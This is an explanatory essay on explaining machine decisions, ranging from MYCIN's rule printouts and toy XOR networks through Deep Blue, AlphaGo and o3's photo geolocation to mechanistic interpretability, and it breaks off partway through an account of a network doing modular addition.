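# Explaining How a Machine Reached Its Answer

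## What "how did it do that?" asks of a trained network

Explainable AI, also known as interpretability research, is the part of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. It mainly studies neural networks, programs that use a very large set of numbers to turn an input (a photograph, a sentence, a set of laboratory results) into an output. Engineers set these numbers through training, a procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are right often enough, rather than choosing them by hand. The resulting system may perform as well as a specialist, but it contains no written method for a person to read. Researchers call such a system a black box because a person can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow what happens in between.

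"How did it do that?" can mean several different questions. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a mole "malignant". The engineer who maintains the network probably wants to know what it computed and in what order. A dermatologist is more likely to ask which facts in the photograph mattered, the ragged border or only the lighting. The patient may ask why the label was "malignant" and not "benign". Whoever buys the system for the hospital may ask how it learned to label moles, including which photographs it was trained on and who labelled them. Everyone wants to know whether the answer is right. Answering one of these questions may not answer another. A full printout of the computation will not tell the patient whether to worry, and a biopsy will settle whether the label was right without showing how the network produced it.

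People who build AI products run into the same split. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a bank of questions that users might ask an AI system and discussed it with 20 designers at IBM. The bank has nine kinds of question: how the system works in general, why it gave this result, why it did not give another, what would happen if the input were different, what change would produce a different result, what change would leave the result the same, and questions about the training data, the output and the performance. Much of the explanation software of the time covered only a few of these. A typical tool listed the features that contributed most to a prediction, such as sneezing and headache for a diagnosis of flu. Liao and colleagues doubted that a doctor would find this enough. A follow-up guide, *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), matched each kind of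 question to techniques that can answer it. For questions about performance, it recommended accuracy figures and a statement of the system's strengths and limits, neither of which requires examining the system's internal workings.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) sorts the people asking by three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the procedure it follows, and the parts that carry out that procedure. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) draws a simpler distinction between "why" questions, about what caused an output, and "why should" questions, about what would justify it. A medical system from the 1970s showed that the answers to these two questions can differ even when every step of a program is written in plain language.

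### A program that could read back its rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. Its knowledge consisted of about 600 if-then rules drawn from physicians. One rule was, roughly, that if an organism is gram-negative (a staining result) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8 on the program's scale) that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules with conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal, which the program tried to settle with further rules or a question to the doctor.

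As it worked, MYCIN kept a record, the "history tree", of every goal, every rule it had tried and why any rule had failed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how a doctor could move around in that record with two commands, WHY and HOW. When MYCIN asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the doctor could type WHY, and the program printed the rule it was working on. It had already established that the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule said, there was strong evidence that the organism belonged to a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moved up one goal and showed that the program needed the family to find the organism's identity. HOW moved down, to show how the program had established a fact. For the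 organism's behaviour towards oxygen, it cited another rule. For the fact that the organism was gram-negative, it printed "You said so", with the number of the question at which the doctor had entered the fact.

This is about as easy as explanation gets, because the program displayed the rule it had used. It could translate the rule into English because all its rules were built from 60 basic expressions, each with a translation template. Scott and colleagues wrote that printing the rules is enough, provided that the rules adequately show why the program took an action.

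The condition often failed. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that by April he had written an essay on why one short rule about the antibiotic tetracycline was so hard to understand. He had the same trouble throughout his later attempt to turn MYCIN's rules into GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. The tetracycline rule forbids the drug to patients under eight. As Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the rule leaves out both the process (the drug settles in developing bone) and the consequence (permanent teeth turn black). MYCIN could apply the rule without error and print it on request, but it could not give these reasons. The experts had not concealed the intermediate steps, which are the same for every child, so a practising doctor has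 no need to go through them. Many physicians could not readily say why the rules they followed were correct.

The order of MYCIN's questions was even harder to explain. A rule's author ordered its conditions strategically, for example to establish meningitis before asking whether it was bacterial, but the rule didn't state that strategy. The order of the rules themselves reflected no strategy, because MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order someone had typed them in. A student who asked why the program considered bacterial meningitis before viral meningitis could get a true answer, that the rules came in that order, without learning any medicine.

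In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, William Swartout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that the knowledge that justifies such a program is needed only while someone is writing it and does not appear in the code. A user who reads an English translation of the code can therefore learn what the program does, but not why that is reasonable.

There is no obvious place to stop adding the missing reasons. The teeth turn black because the drug binds in bone, which raises the question of which ions take part, and a few steps further down Clancey found himself in the theory of chemical bonds. *Explaining Explanations* suggests that an answer is sufficient when one can no longer keep asking why, but hardly anyone goes that far. Most people stop at the black teeth because they already know that nobody wants them. Clancey concluded that the right depth depends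 on the purpose of the explanation and on what the listener already knows. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought such reasons showed that a rule was correct, but by 1993 he called them post hoc design rationales, which help a later reader see why someone wrote the rule and how to improve it.

### Parameters, activations and training

A neural network has no rules to read back. It is built from units, which Jurafsky and Martin (2024) define in the textbook chapter *Neural Networks*. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A very common choice is max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its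 inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters. They stay fixed after training, while the network computes new activations for every input. The parameters start at more or less arbitrary values. The training program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would make the error larger or smaller. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error and moves on to the next example, without anyone writing down steps for solving the task.

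A network small enough to work through by hand shows what this kind of arithmetic can and cannot reveal. Its task is to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest yes-or-no type cannot compute XOR. Such a unit divides the space of inputs with one straight line, and no straight line separates the two cases where one input is on from the cases where neither or both are on. A network with a hidden layer of two units can compute XOR in more than one way.

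Network A computes

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2·h2

Network B computes

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)
y = h1 + h2

Here x1 and x2 are the inputs, h1 and h2 the activations of the hidden units, and y the output. Each network has nine parameters, counting the biases that happen to be zero. The four possible inputs give these values:

| Inputs x1, x2 | A: h1, h2 | A: output | B: h1, h2 | B: output |
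|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same output in every row but compute it differently. Network A counts the inputs that are on. Its h1 is that count, its h2 rises above zero only when both inputs are on, and the output subtracts h2 twice to cancel the count of two. (The weights are from Jurafsky and Martin, whose output unit also applies max(0, z), which changes none of the four answers.) Network B compares the inputs. One hidden unit measures how much the first input exceeds the second, the other measures the reverse, and the output adds the two.

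In Network A, the hidden activations are the same whether only the first input or only the second is on, so that information is lost after one layer. Network B preserves it. Setting h2 to zero makes Network A wrong only when both inputs are on, but it makes Network B wrong only when the second input alone is on. Tracing methods for large networks rely on interventions like this.

Neither network contains the words "exactly one", or anything that corresponds to them. A person who looks at the numbers 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0 has to supply the rule, and the rule holds only for inputs that are fully on or fully off. When both inputs are 0.5, Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0. A textbook author chose Network A's weights, but training could in principle have produced the same nine numbers, so finding out how a network acquired its skill requires evidence from outside the network.

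Networks A and B also illustrate a problem with how researchers test explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) surveyed tests of explanations for language software and found that many of them assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under that assumption, a method that gave different descriptions of the two networks would be at fault, even if both descriptions were correct. One can defend the assumption by pointing out that the networks' predictions differ on inputs at 0.5. But a tester sees only the predictions for inputs they have tried, and the networks make the same predictions on the four inputs that define this task.

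Many accounts can also fit a single network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained one small network, with two hidden layers of three units, on the same XOR task. They searched all its possible sub-networks, or circuits, and found 85 that gave every answer correctly on their own. On average, they found 535.8 ways to read the units of each circuit as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations. In other small networks trained on simple logic tasks, widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of such accounts from 38 to 910,000, though training a network on several tasks at once lowered the number. Méloux and colleagues concede that these toy networks differ drastically from large language models, but their results show that an account can match both the outputs and the activations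 without being the only one that does.

### From nine parameters to billions

An engineer who has the parameters of a large language model can print every multiplication behind a given word of its output, just as one can for Network A. But the model has billions of parameters, and someone reading one number per second without sleep would need almost 32 years for each billion. Looking only at the interesting units would not help either. Each hidden unit in Network A has one job, but many units in large networks are "polysemantic", a term Méloux and colleagues take from earlier work, meaning that one unit encodes several concepts at once. Its activation on a given input may relate to any of them.

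The third difficulty is that no programmer wrote the steps of a trained network, so there is no design rationale to recover. There is only a training procedure, which people understand, and the set of numbers it produced. With MYCIN, by contrast, when a rule lacked its reason, Clancey could ask the physician who had supplied the rule.

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are as explainable as anything else in science. On one standard account, we explain an event by deducing it from laws and known facts. If one of the laws is replaced with a hundred finer ones that jointly entail it, the deduction becomes longer and harder to follow. They argue that it still explains the event, even if it is too complex for anyone to understand. The printout of every multiplication would then count as an explanation of the output, though it would satisfy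 hardly anyone who asks "how did it do that?" Erasmus and colleagues accept this, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that people can understand better. The difficulty does seem to lie there, since the facts are all available but not in a form that a person can use.

### Four demands on an explanation

People who ask for an explanation usually want four things from it. It should be faithful, meaning it correctly describes what produced the answer. It should be complete enough to include everything that mattered to the answer. They should be able to understand it, and it should be useful for what they have to do next, such as repairing the system, contesting a decision or choosing a drug. MYCIN's builders had most of this in mind when they asked for answers that were complete, comprehensible and easy to obtain. MYCIN's explanations were faithful by design,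 because the program printed the rules it had run.

An explanation of a neural network's answer can convince people without accurately describing how the network reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg call the first quality plausibility and the second faithfulness. They give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a justification for each decision, having learned from justifications that people wrote. Its text may sound excellent, but there is no guarantee that it has anything to do with how the system decided. A judge who reads such a text next to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and takes it for the system's actual grounds, may be worse off than with no explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that research on language models has also favored plausibility, since most evaluations of the models' explanations of themselves have measured that quality.

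These demands conflict. The printout is a faithful and complete account of a large network, but nobody can understand it. Any account short enough to understand leaves something out, so, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, it will differ from the network on some inputs. They expect that a strictly faithful explanation of a large model will probably never be found.

Usefulness can part company with faithfulness altogether. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words on which its answer supposedly depended. In fact it highlights random meaningful words whenever the answer is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking cases, distrust the others, and do better at their task, although every highlight was false. Medicine has a gentler example. Students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial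 meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited the idea, Clancey reports, and it remains a good way to remember the sign. (What it gets wrong is the disease. The highlights misdescribe the machine, which is the failure that matters for faithfulness.)

A reader also cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting the words listed as important in an explanation and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that such tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next, and it treats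 measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg would ask how faithful an explanation is for a given task and set of inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. Networks A and B are small enough to try this on. The explanation "It adds up the inputs and cancels the total when both are on" correctly describes Network A's steps for all four on-or-off inputs, but it is false of Network B. "It outputs 1 when exactly one input is on" is true of both networks but describes none of the steps either one takes. It is easier to understand, and it is enough for almost anyone who only wants to use the networks.

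## Why people ask it when a machine matches human skill

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in New York. Kasparov won the first game, resigned the second, and spent much of the week asking to see the machine's printouts. Go players in 2016 and people testing a photograph-reading model in 2025 also wanted to know how a machine had reached its results, but for different purposes.

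### Kasparov and the printouts

Deep Blue's builders knew its method well because they had designed it. One of them, Murray Campbell, described it in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*. The machine examined 100 to 200 million positions a second, usually looking ahead six to eight pairs of moves (one white, one black) and sometimes 20 or more. Special chips scored positions by detecting patterns the team had wired into them, and the main computer used the scores to choose a move.

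Kasparov could not tell from this general account why Deep Blue had played as it did at move 36 of the second game. The machine could have gone after pawns with its queen, as most chess programs of the day would have done. Instead, it exchanged a pair of pawns, then moved its bishop to a square where it blocked Kasparov's only chance of counterplay. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reprints the notes that the grandmaster John Nunn made at the time. Nunn wondered whether the machine had analysed the position very deeply or some subtle programming was involved. Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had stepped in.

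Kasparov had some grounds for distrust. Fine reported for MSNBC, in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, that IBM's programmers agreed to seal the daily printouts but did not promise that Kasparov would ever see them. He wanted an independent arbiter to inspect the log. On the last day, the *New York Times* reported that IBM had hired more grandmasters as advisers and had denied that they were helping.

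Two weeks later, in *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov credited the machine with "a very human sense of danger" and called the second game an enigma he had never solved. He was still waiting for the complete printouts. He also asked for a full scientific account of how IBM had developed such a flexible machine, and for a new match. Before that match, he wanted the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent. The printouts might have shown whether anyone had cheated, while the ten games would have helped Kasparov prepare, even without any explanation of the moves.

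IBM did eventually publish the logs, but only after it had taken the machine apart, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. The logs did not end the argument. In the comments under Silver's article, Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who had worked on Deep Blue, asked why IBM should have to prove a negative. Another reader replied that IBM could have doctored the logs before printing them, and that only a demonstration of the machine finding the same moves on the same settings would have settled the matter. There is no evidence that IBM doctored anything, but the reader's objection holds, because a log can rule out cheating only for someone who already trusts the people who supply it.

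Silver got better evidence by giving the position to three leading chess programs of 2015, all of which chose Deep Blue's 36th move. This cannot show what happened in the room in 1997, but it removes the main reason for suspicion, which was that only a human would play such a move. One program also calculated that the queen move would have kept a strong advantage for White if the same bishop move came next, so the choice that disturbed Kasparov may not have mattered much.

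A later story about the match concerns a different move, and people sometimes confuse the two. Near the end of the first game, which Deep Blue was losing, the machine made a move that puzzled Kasparov. Campbell told UALR Public Radio (2014) that a bug had made it play at random. He had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. He theorized that Kasparov therefore overestimated the machine and resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, attributes to the writer Nate Silver a similar theory that Kasparov took the odd move for a sign of superior intelligence.

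Kasparov's essay supports part of this. He writes that he resigned the second game because he trusted the machine's calculations and assumed it would not have missed the saving line. But he traces his troubles to that game. The claim that the bug caused them is a guess about his state of mind by the people who beat him. The bug did not affect the first game, which Deep Blue lost one move later. Still, Kasparov misunderstood how his opponent worked and probably lost half a point as a result, which would have been enough to tie the match if the other results had stayed the same.

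### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, won four of five games of Go against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, in a largely empty part of the board. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo.

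This time people wanted to know what the move was for, and hardly anyone suspected that a hidden grandmaster had chosen it. *Some questions after move 37* (2016), a blay.se post written during the match, called that idea absurd because no human observer could calculate far enough ahead to see the move's purpose.

AlphaGo's builders could answer this only in part. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* describes how the program combined a search through possible continuations with two neural networks. The policy network proposed moves, and the value network predicted who would win. The program had learned first from thousands of expert games and then from playing against versions of itself. Google also reported that, according to the team's data, the chance that a human would have played this particular move was 1 in 10,000.

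That number explains the commentators' surprise and shows that AlphaGo was not simply copying its human examples. It does not explain why the move was good, since a terrible move could be just as rare. The reasons for playing move 37 lay in the value network's predictions and the search, and neither came with an explanation in the terms that Go players use, such as territory and influence. The builders also had difficulty explaining AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game, when a move by Lee that Google also put at 1 in 10,000 helped him win. In an interview published by the University of Toronto, a researcher said it was hard to work out which of AlphaGo's weaknesses had led to the defeat.

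Professional players wanted to learn from AlphaGo. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version, told Google Arts & Culture that tradition and teaching did not influence AlphaGo's decisions, and that its style had freed human players from them. By the following year, according to Nextgov's *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (2017), professionals were copying some of AlphaGo's unfamiliar opening moves in tournaments. One was an early invasion of a corner where the opponent already has a stone. The copying had not yet brought consistent victories, possibly because the players did not know how best to follow up the move. A Go move is of little use to someone who cannot tell which continuations it prepares. Players kept trying, and Lee (2024), in *8 years later*, says that people around the world have used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies.

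### Naming a place from a photograph

In the spring of 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave a photograph of a beach to o3, then OpenAI's latest model, and asked where it was. The model correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. When asked how it knew, it listed tan sand, medium surf, an American-looking kite and the thick grey sky of a Californian winter. The blogger Scott Alexander did not find this a good explanation, since many beaches have sand and surf. Others thought the model was lying and had used data hidden in the image file, details from earlier conversations or Piper's internet address.

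Alexander describes his own trial in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (in GeoGuessr, players guess where a street photograph was taken). All but one of his pictures were old personal photographs that had never been online. He took screenshots and re-saved them to remove hidden data, then flipped every image left to right. Almost all the places he chose were more than a thousand miles from where he was.

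| Photograph | Where it was | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Near the Texas–New Mexico border | The right region; about 110 miles off when pressed |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | North of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A student's room | Sonoma State University, California | Ohio State University, offered only as an example |
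| Close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
| Close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges; the Mekong came fourth |
| The house with the lawn | Westland, Michigan | A suburb of Minneapolis |

Alexander concluded that Piper's result was neither cheating nor coincidence, but the model's explanations satisfied him less. For the plain, it seemed to jump to the right region on too little evidence, and when he asked how it knew the altitude, it mainly cited the type of grass and the colour of the sky. It gave a more specific reason for ranking the Mekong low, writing that upstream dams now trap the silt, so the river has lately looked less brown. Alexander's photograph dated from 2008. When he reran the test and supplied the date, the Mekong moved up to first place, although the model put the spot over a thousand miles from the right one. This was a single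 trial, but it is the only one of these explanations that he could test by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changed.

Alexander's readers ran more tests, which he collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*. One reader, using the name Disordered Fermion, tried ten photographs. The model came within about 3 km on four of them, missed three by between 230 and 760 km, and missed the other three by 3,800 km or more, including a scene in Illinois that it placed in Japan. Fermion noticed that it did best at tourist destinations. Alexander called this the most insightful rule of thumb he had seen. It fits his own results, since the Californian beach and the Nepalese trail draw many visitors and his old street in Michigan does not. The model's explanations, which cited details such as sand and sky, would not have led anyone to this rule.

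The rule suggests that the explanation lies in training, where the model had seen more pictures of popular places. Another reader, Daniel Kang, thought OpenAI had probably trained o3 on games of this kind, because the answers are so easy to check. Alexander found this plausible but noted that older models that probably had not had such training did almost as well on one public test.

Sam Patterson, a highly ranked GeoGuessr player, tested the suspicion that o3 relied on a trick. He played five rounds against it and narrowly lost, according to Willison (2025), in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. He also planted false coordinates in the image files. The model read the coordinates, which pointed to suburban Bangkok, but dismissed them as inconsistent with the Andean scene in the picture. In a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*,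 Patterson concedes that a web search probably helped in one round, but says the model was still very capable without it. He found most of its remarks about signs and road lines accurate and inferred that it had based its guesses on them. This inference is weaker than his other evidence, because a remark can be true of the photograph without having played any part in the guess.

### What the asker wants to do

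Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, hold that a reason explains something to a person only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps that person act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. For example, if a friend who knows that a car's owner dislikes red asks why the car is red, a suitable answer is that the dealer had no other colour in stock. The car is also red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, but that answer suits a physics lesson. Philosophical accounts often treat explanation as a relation between facts that holds whoever is asking, which Besold and Uckelman think is of little use for explaining a machine's decision.

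By this standard, someone who suspects a trick needs the other possible causes ruled out, which doesn't require explaining how the machine works. Alexander and Patterson did this by controlling what reached the model. Kasparov could not control anything, because IBM was the organiser, the sponsor and his opponent, so he had to ask for the log.

Most people who use such a system want to know whether its skill will hold in the next case. Fermion's ten photographs give a rough answer, as would the ten games that Kasparov wanted in advance have done. Campbell doubts that a record of this kind is enough in medicine. He asks how anyone can trust a recommendation from a system that cannot explain it, and argues that a reasonable explanation would help a doctor decide how much weight to give a diagnosis. His argument is persuasive when the patient is unlike those in the record, provided that the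 explanation is faithful.

Someone learning from a machine needs more than correct answers. The Go professionals could see every move AlphaGo made and had no reason to doubt that the moves were strong, but they lacked the ideas they needed to know when to play such a move and what to do afterwards. Clancey's medical students had much the same problem with MYCIN's rules.

People also ask so that they can contest a decision. Besold and Uckelman give the example of a bank that turns down a loan and tells the applicant that the algorithm said no. They write that this is a reason in the way that "because I said so" is a reason for refusing a child more sweets. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal, or to do better next time, needs to know which facts counted against them, and the bank's record of excellent predictions would not tell them that. Some legal systems now give people a right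 to an explanation of certain automated decisions.

Lee asked a different kind of question about AlphaGo. He had thought it was "merely a machine" that calculated probabilities, but Move 37 changed his mind, and he called the program creative.

### Explaining the intelligence away

On one old view, Lee would no longer have called AlphaGo creative if someone had completely explained move 37 to him. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Alan Turing remarked that once people can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, they regard it as a kind of unimaginative donkey work rather than thinking. He said one might then be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand". On that definition, building a thinking machine would mean building one that does interesting things without our quite understanding how.

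People who train neural networks today are in much the position Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He proposed building a simple machine and teaching it, rather than programming an adult mind directly. He wrote that the machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

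Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT opened his 1966 paper on the program ELIZA with the saying that to explain is to explain away. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by picking keywords out of what a person typed and turning the sentence into a question. Weizenbaum wrote that such programs dazzle people until someone explains in plain language how they work. The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and, in his words, moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios.

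Weizenbaum's claim resembles what researchers now call the AI effect. The usual slogan, which goes back to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that intelligence is whatever machines have not done yet. Weizenbaum says that people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand it, while on Tesler's version they stop once it succeeds, even if they don't understand it. Deep Blue can't show which of them is right, because its success and its method became public together. Campbell has noticed how readily people now say that of course computers play chess well, since the rules and goals are so well defined, but he points out that it still took the field about 50 years.

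Nobody looks at o3 and thinks "I could have written that", since nobody wrote its parameters. If understanding were the only thing that removed the impression of intelligence, the impression should have lasted. But for Alexander it begins to fade within a single essay. He starts by comparing himself to a chimpanzee looking at a helicopter. By the end he is a little calmer, because the model seems to use cues that a human could follow, such as vegetation and rock type. He then asks whether this is a saner view or only how things feel once they have happened, and whether he will end up dismissing anything at all as "simple pattern-matching".

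His worry seems justified. "Pattern-matching" covers a broad family of methods and doesn't explain how o3 identified Gorak Shep from a heap of rocks, so a person who finds the phrase deflating has not received the explanation Weizenbaum had in mind. Lee had the opposite experience. He already thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities, which was roughly right, but a single move outweighed that description. General descriptions like these appear to matter little to whether people think a machine is intelligent, and familiarity probably matters more.

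Even a full explanation should dispel the impression only in some cases. If Campbell is right about the bug, the move that kept Kasparov's team awake came from no plan, and anyone who learns this should stop admiring it. But the 36th move of the second game is still as strong as it ever was, even though Deep Blue found it by searching millions of positions and not by sensing danger. The search explains why the move was strong. Turing's remark applied to brains as well as machines. If understanding a process were enough to show that it was not thinking, a complete neuroscience would show that nobody had ever thought.

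### Experiments on who wants an explanation

People insist on an explanation more from some than from others. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, Explaining, and Utilizing Medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied why patients resist medical software that performs as well as a doctor. They ran five preregistered experiments with 2,699 participants. In the first, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin for cancer, then wrote out an explanation and rated their understanding again. A lower second rating shows that a person had overestimated what they knew, and the drop was larger for the doctor. In the later experiments, people claimed to understand the doctor's decision better than the algorithm's, and this made them less willing to use the algorithm.

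Briefly explaining how the algorithm reached its decision made participants more willing to use it. Cadario and colleagues then tested this outside the laboratory with Google advertisements for a skin-cancer app (a sample of 14,013) and found that a short explanation helped there too. The benefit to patients is less clear than the benefit to sellers, because the experiments measured how well people felt they understood the algorithm and whether they would use it, and a short, pleasing but false explanation might have improved both just as much.

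Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, found the same illusion in decisions beyond medicine, again by comparing how well people thought they understood a decision before and after they tried to explain it. They suggest that people project their own way of deciding onto another person more readily than onto an algorithm, and mistake the result for knowledge. If so, a good part of the demand for explanations from machines comes from a false belief that humans have already explained themselves. Kasparov was an exception, because he read a human sense of danger into Deep Blue, and doing so served him badly.

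The demand is still reasonable despite the illusion. We can question a doctor further and hold her responsible for her answer, and we know from a lifetime's experience how people go wrong. That experience is a poor guide to a model that mistakes Illinois for Japan, an error few human players would make. But the experiments do weaken the case for refusing a machine's advice purely because its reasoning is hidden while accepting a consultant's without question.

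*Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants, none of them experts. Participants favoured interpretable systems across a wide range of uses, whether the system decided alone or only advised a person, and regardless of its accuracy. They thought interpretability mattered most when the stakes were high or the system was allocating scarce resources. When some of the studies made them choose between interpretability and accuracy, they prioritised accuracy, and did so most strongly in those same situations.

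## The view that an explanation must trace the computation inside

Sam Patterson could check whether o3's remarks about signs and road lines were accurate, but not whether o3 had relied on them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of explainable AI that tries to turn a network's internal computation into steps a person can follow, think that only examining that computation can settle the second question. They argue that a network computes its output from the input, the parameters and the activations these produce, so the causes of an answer lie there. On this view, an account is faithful if it describes those causes correctly, and an account of anything else can agree with the network only by luck.

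Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and hold that a network already contains the explanation of its answers. To do well on new inputs, it has to learn regularities in its training data, and the internal structures that hold those regularities also produce the answers. Anyone who ignores these structures has to treat the network as an oracle. They can believe an answer because the network has usually been right, but that reason has nothing to do with what the answer is about.

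This view sets a higher standard than matching outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "explanatorily faithful", over a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate values it gives at each layer match the network's activations. Networks A and B would therefore need different explanations. The printout of every multiplication would meet this standard perfectly, so they also ask that the account be much shorter than the computation and still let a person predict what the network will do. Nobody knows whether large networks can generally be explained this way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" holds that people can understand the methods of networks that generalise. They concede that it is a conjecture and that their field cannot succeed if it is false. There may be no shorter account of a network that has only memorised its training examples.

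### Parts, activities and organisation

The word "mechanism" comes from the philosophy of science. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen's definition, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what they do and how they are organised. A bicycle's drive is a mechanism in this sense. Its pedals, sprockets and chain each push, turn or pull something, and together they move the bicycle only when they are connected in the right way.

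In a neural network, the parts are usually features, internal signals that respond to something a person can recognise, such as a curve in an image or a mention of Texas. Features act by strengthening or weakening one another, and the connections between them determine how they are organised.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a mechanism shows how a regularity comes about, and therefore what one could change to get a different result. The rule that o3 does best at tourist destinations is only a regularity, and an engineer cannot learn from it which part of o3 to alter.

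Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions that an account must meet to count as mechanistic. It must concern the network itself and not the software around it, refer to things that are really in the network, trace a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. Several accounts may meet all four, so a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), collects criteria from the philosophy of science for choosing between them. It gives most weight to simplicity, success on data that the explainer had not seen, and being hard to vary, a quality taken from the physicist David Deutsch. The paper scores an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the observed data, minus the explanation's complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if every small edit, such as dropping or swapping a part, lowers this score.

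By these criteria, Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that the circuits in published research are accurate and testable but poorly connected. Researchers mostly explain one task at a time, and hardly any general laws predict which circuits a network will contain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare listing all of a model's features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

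### A network that adds modulo 113

The explanation closest to complete is of a toy task. A network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For 70 and 60, the sum is 130, so the answer is 17. Hours on a clock work the same way, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an account of how a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, had learned to do this task.

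The network treats the numbers as angles. For a frequency w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, it turns the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). It then combines these by two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

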